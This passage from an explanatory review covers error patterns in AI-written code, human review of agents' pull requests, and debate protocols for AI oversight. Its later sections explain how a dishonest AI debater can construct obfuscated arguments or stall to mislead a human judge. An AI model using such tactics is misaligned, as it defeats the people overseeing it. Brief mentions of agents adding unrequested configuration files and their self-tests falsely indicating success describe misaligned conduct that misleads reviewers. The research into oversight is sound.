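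The silent failures were also spread unevenly across the code. About 36% were in code that handles input, 22% in configuration and 21% in calls to other functions. Of the 52 vulnerabilities that agents introduced, 32 were in configuration. The networking company that Kansab and colleagues studied treats configuration changes as needing little or no review. That may be reasonable for handwritten configuration, but some of these agents generated whole configuration files that nobody had asked for.

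### Newer agents

Current agents are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and researchers now test them on longer work. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages. Each of the 73 tasks had two to ten stages, reconstructed from the histories of real projects. After each stage, hidden tests checked the agent's code. The agent did not see the results before it received the next requirements and continued from the code it had written.

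Across all ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of finished features did. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. The agents mostly built on their own earlier errors and rarely broke things that already worked. Those earlier errors contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed an earlier error 50 times and repaired it 34 times.

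Three AI models assigned these labels from the records of the agents' work. One of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them in 56 of 60 cases about whether the agent had noticed.

The agents' tests of their own code were a poor guide to whether it would pass the hidden tests. Stages passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's final tests passed, and 45.2% of the time when they failed. An agent that has misread a requirement will tend to write a test with the same misreading. Wang and colleagues looked at 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent had tested every requirement, had no earlier failure to deal with, and saw its own tests pass. Over half had wrong logic or a misread requirement, and about a quarter had a missed case or an incomplete implementation.

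Interface errors were still common, but in most of them the agent did not seem to have invented anything. The agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling in 228 stages, and 61% of these cases involved a mismatch such as a missing function or a wrong type. About three quarters of the missing names were in requirements that the agent had already received. A reviewer with those requirements could quickly check for the names, but someone reading only the latest change might not know that the names should exist.

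Some errors lie in how parts of the code work together, rather than in any one place. In November, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CrossSWE*, tested five models on 171 tasks that require changes in at least two repositories, the separate collections of files in which projects keep their code. The researchers tried the original developers' changes in every combination and kept only tasks where every incomplete set failed. In one task, a login service had to keep several cookies as a list, and a web gateway had to send each one separately. Fixing only one of the two programs would leave users unable to log in reliably.

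The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of the tasks. Inconsistencies between repositories were the most common type of failure, at 44.2%, partly because the researchers chose only tasks where such inconsistencies were possible. When they split the two-repository tasks so that the model had to change only one side, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose to 64.6%, so coordination explains only a small part of the difficulty.

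These errors are hard for a reviewer to catch, though, because a pull request normally covers one repository, and each half of an inconsistent change can look correct on its own. The reviewer may also lack access to the other repository.

Neither benchmark gave the same tasks to human developers under the same conditions. People also build on their own unnoticed mistakes and forget to update the other half of a system. The results show where agents fail, but not that people would fail less often or differently.

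### Familiar bugs

Many bugs in AI-written code are ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of their bug categories also occur in human code, and that hallucination is the main phenomenon particular to AI. Models learn from public code, including its bugs. Improta and colleagues cite work by Jesse and colleagues in which code-completion models reproduced simple, well-known human bugs. A language model could assign such a bug as high a probability as its fix.

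In C, too, the five most common warnings for both gpt-oss-20B and Qwen2.5-Coder are the same five as for human programmers, but the proportions differ. Unused parameters make up 8% of the warnings about human code, 12% for gpt-oss-20B and 22% for Qwen2.5-Coder. A reviewer used to human-written C would look for the right kinds of problems but would expect them in different proportions.

The newest model that Improta and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8, writes code that is even more like human code. They gave the model, which Anthropic released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which older models had tended to produce the same kinds of warning. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. The analysers found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code, in a similar mix of ODC classes. The unused structures and empty classes that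 had distinguished the older models' code were mostly gone.

Security was the exception, with warnings in about 30% of Claude's functions and 23% of the human ones. The gap was clearest in Python, at 28% and 15.5%. Claude's Python had 26 warnings about command injection, compared with 8 in the human code, and its C had twice as many race conditions as the human programmers' C. Both were also typical weaknesses of AI code in the main study. These are small numbers from deliberately difficult tasks, with one attempt at each, but they suggest that some differences persist from one generation of models to the next while others disappear.

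### Are the errors clustered?

AI errors in software cluster, a possibility that Schneier and Sanders's claim left open. One rule about unused parameters accounts for 37% of the warnings about Qwen2.5-Coder's Python. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, 26 of the 150 tasks produced 63% of the silent failures, and on each of those 26 tasks at least three of the seven systems left the same weakness. In FeatureArc, agents passed a stage 70.2% of the time after passing the previous one and 22.6% of the time after failing it. Part of that gap comes from weak agents and hard tasks, but a gap of over 40 percentage points remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. A reviewer who finds one error in an agent's work has good reason to look for another in whatever the agent built on top of it.

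Analysers exaggerate the clustering somewhat because they only flag mistakes that programmers have seen often enough to write rules for. If a model also made bizarre errors, each different from the last, Pylint would miss most of them, and its warnings would still form neat groups. The FeatureArc result is better evidence because hidden tests can catch any error that changes the tested behaviour.

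AI errors don't always cluster in different places from human errors. The older models' code had more unused parameters and debugging leftovers than human code, and fewer overcomplicated functions. That pattern had largely faded by Claude Opus 4.8, which supports Ray Dillinger's point about successive generations of models. But on 63% of the 600 tasks, Claude's code produced a warning of the same kind that the older models had in common. The task itself seems to predict some of the errors, whichever model does the work.

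Most of these studies also describe what kinds of errors models make, but not where in a change the errors occur. The large comparisons covered isolated functions, so they cannot show whether a model's errors tend to be in the core logic that reviewers read first or in the settings file they skim.

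## People predicting and reviewing AI errors

Knowing that AI errors cluster helps a reviewer only if the reviewer also knows where. Few people have seen a list of a model's typical faults, so most judge a model by the answers they have seen and by what they know about people, who can usually add if they can do calculus. Researchers have tested these judgments mainly with exam-style questions, because those have known answers. The evidence on code written by AI agents also includes records of who reviewed it, surveys of reviewers and a few experiments.

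### Are easy questions safe?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared people's expectations with the errors of 32 language models from 2020 to 2023, made by OpenAI, Meta and BigScience, an open research project. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, name the largest city near a given place, answer science questions and rearrange information, for instance by shortening a conference schedule.

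The researchers first needed a measure of how hard each question looks to people. They asked participants to estimate how likely people were to fail, then looked for a feature of the questions that matched the estimates. For addition, the best match was the number of carries, and for anagrams it was the number of letters. They converted these features to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

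The models answered 15 different wordings of each question. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means the model declined to answer or wrote something that wasn't an answer.

People's expectations helped predict where the models would make errors. In almost every combination of task and model family, the models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people. This counts against the strongest version of Schneier and Sanders's claim, in which AI errors come at random. But the models also made errors on easy questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

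A model's work would be easiest to check if the model answered every question correctly up to a certain difficulty and every harder question incorrectly. Even a weak model with such a sharp boundary would be easy to supervise. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to this pattern and found no clear improvement as models became larger or had more training to follow instructions.

Newer models also avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 answered almost all of them, and was hardly more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones. Much of the early models' "avoidance" was text that made no sense as an answer, rather than caution. In newer models, plausible wrong answers had largely replaced this nonsense, and they are harder to notice.

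In a second study, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that people typically accepted wrong answers as right 10% to 40% of the time. Acceptance of wrong answers was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Participants could tell that a question was hard, but they still accepted too many wrong answers to hard questions. Similarly, the auditors who planned by part of the business knew which errors were common but made little use of that knowledge. The participants were shown each answer, so they did not miss errors by looking in the wrong place.

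Most participants were not experts, and few people could check a graduate chemistry answer by reading it. Trained reviewers might do better in their own field, but overconfidence in AI answers seems to be common. In research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people generally overestimated how accurate language models' answers were (UC Irvine, 2025). Explanations that conveyed the model's uncertainty helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

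The figures from Zhou and colleagues describe a past generation of models, none of which used external tools or the long reasoning that is now standard. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València, where several of the researchers work, said that the same problems remained in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues published dozens of anecdotal examples, which show that newer models could still fail at easy questions but not how often they did.

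One remedy is to make models decline more often. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes work on a rule that makes a model reply "I don't know" whenever its estimated confidence is below a threshold, such as 80%. The aim is to create a range of easy questions that the model either answers correctly or declines to answer. This would restore one of the cues that people rely on with each other, but only if the confidence estimates are good.

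### Generalising from one answer to another

People who use a model soon form a view of what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a single answer changes that view. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

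For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, does not affect what people expect in arithmetic. A statistical model of the responses predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also seemed to take difficulty into account, as one sensibly would when judging a student. If the AI got a simple question about colour right, they inferred little about its ability in chemistry, but if it got the question wrong, they expected it to fail at chemistry too.

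To see whether these inferences suit language models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models with a formula:

```
score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)
```

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will be right. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. Someone who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad has an α of 1, and someone who uses the model only when at least 99% sure it will be right has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the score over many pairs of questions and rescaled it so that 1 was the best possible result.

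GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when α was 1 (0.569) and lowest when α was 99 (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest when α was 99 (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse in high-stakes use because people become overconfident about them.

That ranking is fragile. The best and worst scores at the strictest setting differ by only 0.013, the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the published table gives no margin of error. The beliefs in the formula are also estimates from a small language model trained on the survey, not the views of people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. The low scores across all the models are a more robust result. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly how much people would doubt a wrong answer. People would apparently give a wrong answer from any of the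 eight models about a 60% chance of being right.

Users can get more wrong answers from a more capable model if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second can answer every question the first can, and more. But a user who has seen it succeed at advanced calculus will probably trust it with simple calculus too, and so may get more wrong answers than a user of the first model. Code reviewers could make the same mistake if they watched an agent write a difficult algorithm correctly and then skimmed the agent's settings file, though Vafa and colleagues did not test this.

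### Tests on newer models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that experts can still partly predict where models fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on tasks that human experts had rated as less difficult and more feasible to predict. The models' own ratings were a worse guide, and their stated confidence did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. However, the experts only rated the tasks and did not have to find errors in the models' work.

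A model's own judgment of which problems are easy may be a poor guide to which parts of its work need checking. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each in two versions, one of which included an extra passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage lowered the share of correct answers by about 12 percentage points, with the largest drop on problems the models rated as easy. On average, the models also rated a problem as easier when it included the passage, even though they got it wrong more often. No people took the test, so the results do not show whether the passage would also have misled students.

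Some AI errors may resemble the ones people make. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models and people made similar categories of errors in similar proportions. But the comparison covers only the 56 tasks on which both people and models made at least one mistake. It excludes tasks that only the models got wrong, where the errors that surprise people most would probably be.

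### Teaching people where a model fails

The obvious way to correct people's wrong expectations of a model is to tell them where it fails. In an earlier attempt, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automatically grouped a model's errors, described each group in words and taught users the descriptions. This training made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

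*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines which step had failed in teaching people where models make errors. The researchers first checked whether the models had any failure patterns worth teaching, using two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a group of questions. The *error ratio* is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. If a model makes 100 errors on a test, 30 of them on the test's 80 fraction problems, the fraction group has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 30/50, or 0.6. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the questions wrong.

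On a set of school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, GPT-3.5 was usually wrong on five skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o was usually wrong on only one, which covered 11.2%. These figures exclude one skill on which accuracy was zero, because it would have skewed the comparison. A user of GPT-4o therefore has less to learn, but that knowledge is also less useful, since almost 90% of the errors are in skills where the model is usually right. Warning people about skills with lower error rates would cover more errors, but it would also mean warning them about work that is mostly correct.

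The next step was to find the patterns automatically, since nobody can sort every new model's errors by hand. One method came close to recovering the known patterns by giving GPT-4o the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common. The method from the earlier study did not, so its users may have learned inaccurate descriptions of the patterns.

In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching people the patterns made them better at predicting when the model would fail, but showed no such benefit in how many questions they answered correctly with its help. These results are compatible because a person may know that the model is bad at a certain kind of algebra and still be unable to solve the problem without it.

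A reviewer's task lies somewhere between the two, because the reviewer doesn't have to rewrite the code but has to do more than predict that something is likely to be wrong. Neither measure is a detection rate, so the study cannot show how much the same lessons would help in code review.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

People left a recorded review on about 16% of the 33,596 pull requests by AI agents that Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. The pull requests came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from AI systems, 10% only from people and 31% from both.

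Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects, and these figures are less alarming next to the human ones. The table shows their results recalculated as shares of all pull requests, including those with no review.

| Recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
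| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In these projects, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to go without a review. People took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The high overall figure of 61% must therefore come mostly from other projects, some of which may have few people available to review.

Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests but fewer than 2% on pull requests written by people. Excluding these and other commands to automated systems, people left about 0.6 comments per reviewed agent pull request and 1.1 per reviewed human pull request. The remaining comments include some that don't evaluate the code, such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

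People can read code without leaving a review on GitHub. The developer who gave the agent its task may have checked the result in an editor before opening the pull request, and a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting. Someone can also approve a change without reading it. The records are good evidence of how people and AI systems divide the visible work of reviewing, but poor evidence of how much code people have inspected. They also don't include a count of the errors that got through.

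When people do discuss an agent's code, they seem to discuss it for longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Only 6,519 of these conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been more careful, the code may have had more problems, or they may have had to repeat their requests to the agent.

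### What reviewers say they do

Project records contain little about what reviewers were thinking. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The same respondents appear in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, where many described checking AI-written code more deeply.

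| Reported by respondents | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. They were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence, and more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check. But respondents gave largely the same technical reasons for stopping a review, whether a person or an AI had written the code.

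Respondents based their trust in human-written changes on the author's track record and knowledge of that part of the program, while for AI-written changes they gave more weight to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and to whether the change was small and limited in scope.

Losing the author's record matters because reviewers use that record to decide how much to trust a change and where to look within it. Suppose a programmer called Marta writes careful database queries but often forgets about time zones. A colleague who reviews her work will go straight to the dates, and will read her first change to the payment code more closely than her fiftieth. Reviewers cannot learn an agent's habits so easily, because many people use the same agent with very different instructions, and its developer can replace the underlying model without changing the name. A reviewer can infer from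 the prompter's expertise whether the request made sense, and perhaps whether someone competent has checked the result, but not which line the model got wrong.

In principle, reviewers could learn an agent's typical errors faster and better than they learn a colleague's. If a model makes the same kinds of errors in many projects, the teams that use it could pool their records. They would need to note the model version with each error.

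Without such a record, reviewers have to work out the risks from the change itself. They can do this by reasoning through critical cases, which works for the cases they think of. In the free-shipping example, a reviewer who considers an order of exactly 50 euros will find the wrong comparison. But nobody thinking about shipping would list a slow card payment, so the shortened timeout could easily get through. Reviewers using this method rely on their expectations about the task instead of expectations about the author, and they can miss an error that neither would predict.

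### What reviewers accept and choose

The survey recorded what people said about their own reviewing, which may differ from what they do. In the file-order experiment, most participants thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the errors, but it clearly had for one of the two errors. Only a study of code with known errors can show whether more suspicious reviewers catch more of them.

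Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarise such an experiment, which Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran with 385 developers. Each developer decided whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code, and some of the revisions were incorrect. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

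This is hard to reconcile with the survey if 43.9% of reviewers really do block uncertain AI-written changes and only 19.4% block uncertain human-written ones. People may overstate how differently they treat AI-written code, or the two studies may concern different situations. Survey respondents had whole pull requests in mind and might have worried about who would maintain the code, whereas a single labeled revision raises few such concerns. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, but it is better evidence than the survey on whether an AI label alone changes what reviewers let through, because it measured their decisions.

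Smaller experiments had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer pull requests labelled as machine-written, but the effect was small and the supposed author was a repair tool that predated language models. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants who knew that an AI had written the code were better at finding and repairing its errors, though the evidence that they also searched the code more was weak (p = 0.078). The difference in tasks may explain why knowing the author helped in this experiment while a label made no clear difference in the larger one. People who have to repair code can follow up on a suspicion by tracing where a value comes from and trying things out, whereas someone who only has to accept or reject a revision can become more suspicious without learning more about where the error is.

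If the result on complexity holds for whole pull requests, a team might gain more by asking agents for simpler changes than by labelling the agents' work. The result also suggests that reviewers are weakest where they most need to be careful. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study likewise accepted many wrong answers to questions they could see were hard.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals examined four real vulnerabilities. For each one, they chose the better of two patches that compiled and passed the relevant tests. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but participants did not know this. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the patches and let them choose again. The researchers made this claim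 about the chosen patch in some groups and the rejected patch in others, which made it possible to separate the effect of the claim from people's general tendency to change their minds when asked twice.

Participants showed signs of bias against AI. They tended to switch patches when they were told that a human had written the one they had rejected, and some said that this was why. But most ignored the information about authorship. Both patches came from language models, so the preference had no technical basis.

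The experiment measured which patch people preferred, not whether they could detect a faulty one. Participants had to choose one of the two even if they thought neither was good enough, so picking the better of two flawed patches did not show that they had caught either flaw.

Participants said that, apart from correctness, they favoured patches that came with a clear explanation of how they fixed the vulnerability, kept the existing functions working and looked easy to install. A clear explanation is some evidence that a human author understood the problem, but it is weaker evidence for a language model, which can write an equally fluent explanation for a patch that leaves the vulnerability open.

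## Debate: who finds the flaw

A fluent explanation from one AI system is better evidence if a second, equally capable system has tried to show that it is wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate on this basis in 2018. The judge does not need a good idea of where errors are likely to be, as long as the honest debater can find the flaw.

### How a debate narrows to one step

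*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large pull request. One AI system wrote the code and a second reviews it.

1. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function on that input, step by step, and says that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and says that the library doesn't behave that way.
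4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up which version is installed, and never needs to understand the rest of the change.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. An argument of about a million steps would need only twenty rounds. This matters because the debaters often can't write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short.

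But the opponent has to choose correctly every time. If one wrong choice leads to a step that is correct, the judge sides with the liar. The original theory avoided this difficulty by assuming very powerful debaters. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the honest debater had to be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater can do.

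### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human judges and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, with so few flawed steps among so many sound ones that neither side could find them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, by showing that it lacks a property all primes share. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that 91 is 7 × 13. Their example uses the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this one.

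Suppose that Alice falsely claims that 91 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 9.5, so she offers two claims:

- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

Bob objects to the second claim, because 7 divides 91. Now suppose they are debating a 617-digit product of two enormous primes. Bob's test still shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of Alice's two claims is false. To say which, he would have to know roughly how large the smaller factor is. Each correct choice between two halves would give him another binary digit of that factor, and after about a thousand of these he would have factored the number. RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do this in a reasonable time.

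Like Bob, Alice doesn't know the factor, but she doesn't need to. She splits each range Bob picks, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but doubt that it would fool a judge in practice. Bob could explain that factoring is very hard, so his failure to find a factor means little. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments. For every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that they could not tell from an honest one.

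Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims to argue from.

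Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. An expert may know the answer from long experience and still need a long, unfamiliar argument to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of each of two honest arguments. The mapped parts already had around 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument has a mistake somewhere without being able to point to it, just as an honest opponent does with an obfuscated argument.

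*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that the honest debater can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could fail to give the same result as a full examination.

A dishonest debater can also win by stalling. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models a debater who keeps making plausible claims that take a long time to disprove, until the judge runs out of patience. More time would solve that problem because the opponent can find the flaw, but it would not help much with an obfuscated argument.

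### One bad step in a hundred

If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, checking one step at random catches the error 1% of the time, and checking ten different steps catches it 10% of the time. If the argument has a million steps, one random check has a one in a million chance of catching the error, however the debaters organise the steps into rounds. The honest debater considers every step equally likely to be wrong (a flat prior, in search theory), so a debate finds the flaw no more often than an auditor's random sample of the same size would.

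A very large penalty for anyone caught lying could make up for the low chance of getting caught, but it would also fall on honest debaters, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of steps, whether they are right or wrong. An honest argument then fails a random check 1% of the time, and the argument with one bad step fails about 2% of the time. A penalty large enough to deter liars would therefore fall on honest debaters half as often as on liars.

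Random checks work much better when a conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. If at least 25 of an argument's 100 steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, checking one step at random exposes a false conclusion at least 25% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find any flaw.

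### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly-efficient debate method of 2024 requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, so that an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win. For a pull request, however, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

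Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing but change who has to find the error. In their protocol, first published in June 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be right. The more likely he says it is, the larger Alice's starting reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
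3. Bob says how likely the subclaims are to be true. If these new probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the difference and loses when she got it wrong. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

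Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose her conclusion is false and rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a 99% chance of being true, because each is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages out to zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

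Bob's job is therefore to state an error prior. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same comparison with code review, where people find it hard to spot bugs by reading but can often estimate from the code's structure where they are likely to be. Reviewers usually keep their priors in their heads, but Bob has to write his down and loses points when Alice can show it is wrong.

### Why Bob doesn't need the truth

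When a subclaim is too hard for Bob to answer, he only needs to give probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over many questions. This property, *computational indistinguishability*, means that Alice has no practical way to win more than a tiny amount by betting against Bob's estimates.

The proof constructs such a Bob by correcting his mistakes. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a strategy that beats him on average, the procedure shifts his probabilities to remove her advantage, then repeats the check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this takes only a limited number of corrections, so Bob's effort is a limited multiple of Alice's. But nobody could run the procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to produce him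 some other way.

The work required also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. An argument with 100 steps would therefore need several rounds of a few subclaims each, instead of the single round in the example.

### Fragile arguments

The same example shows what can go wrong for an honest prover. Suppose all 100 steps and the conclusion are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, a probability of 0% for the conclusion and 99% for each step. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each step, so Alice earns only 0.01 for pointing to a step.

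To rule this out, the protocol requires the honest prover to have an argument that does not depend too precisely on its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable at a given point if the following holds for every ε:

```
if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,
then the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε
```

A low ρ means a robust argument. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its steps to be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that a claim about a drug depends on what the majority of studies found, and two thirds of them found that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

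Under the main theorem, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of levels, if they can answer every subclaim and their argument is ρ-stable throughout. Against a suitable Bob, any prover earns at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions they answer correctly, plus a small error term. Lying therefore lowers the prover's reward, but often by very little, because the honest reward is small. With three levels, it is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100.

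The guarantee covers averages over many questions, so the protocol may still accept a particular false claim. It also relies on the person in the last round being right. The protocol rejects a true claim supported only by fragile arguments, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Three of the co-authors found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the theorem and corrected it in the July 2026 version. The theorem is about idealised debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

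Stability is a hard condition for software to meet. In the pull request example, it requires Alice to provide enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. But one wrong setting can break an otherwise perfect program. In the free-shipping change, Alice could add fifty tests of shipping fees, and none would show that slow payments now fail.

### Random checks with a limit on fragility

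*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for further debate, using a calculation that gives each one a suitable chance of selection.

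Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, and that a majority is enough. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support her, and if he checks eight, his chance is more than 90%. If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 support her, one bad paper would overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too fragile.

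Bob can find the flaw without knowing where it is if he knows how many flaws there would have to be. If he has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, he will reach a false one after three rounds in one of every 64 debates, on average. About 150 debates would then give him a 90% chance of catching the error. By comparison, if each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 970,299 claims.

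Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than the earlier one. It holds for every individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, and that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask for such judgments and use the answers. Knowing where errors tend to be might be one way around this limit, since the proof assumes that human judgments have no pattern for the debaters to exploit.

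### Debates in which one side is wrong
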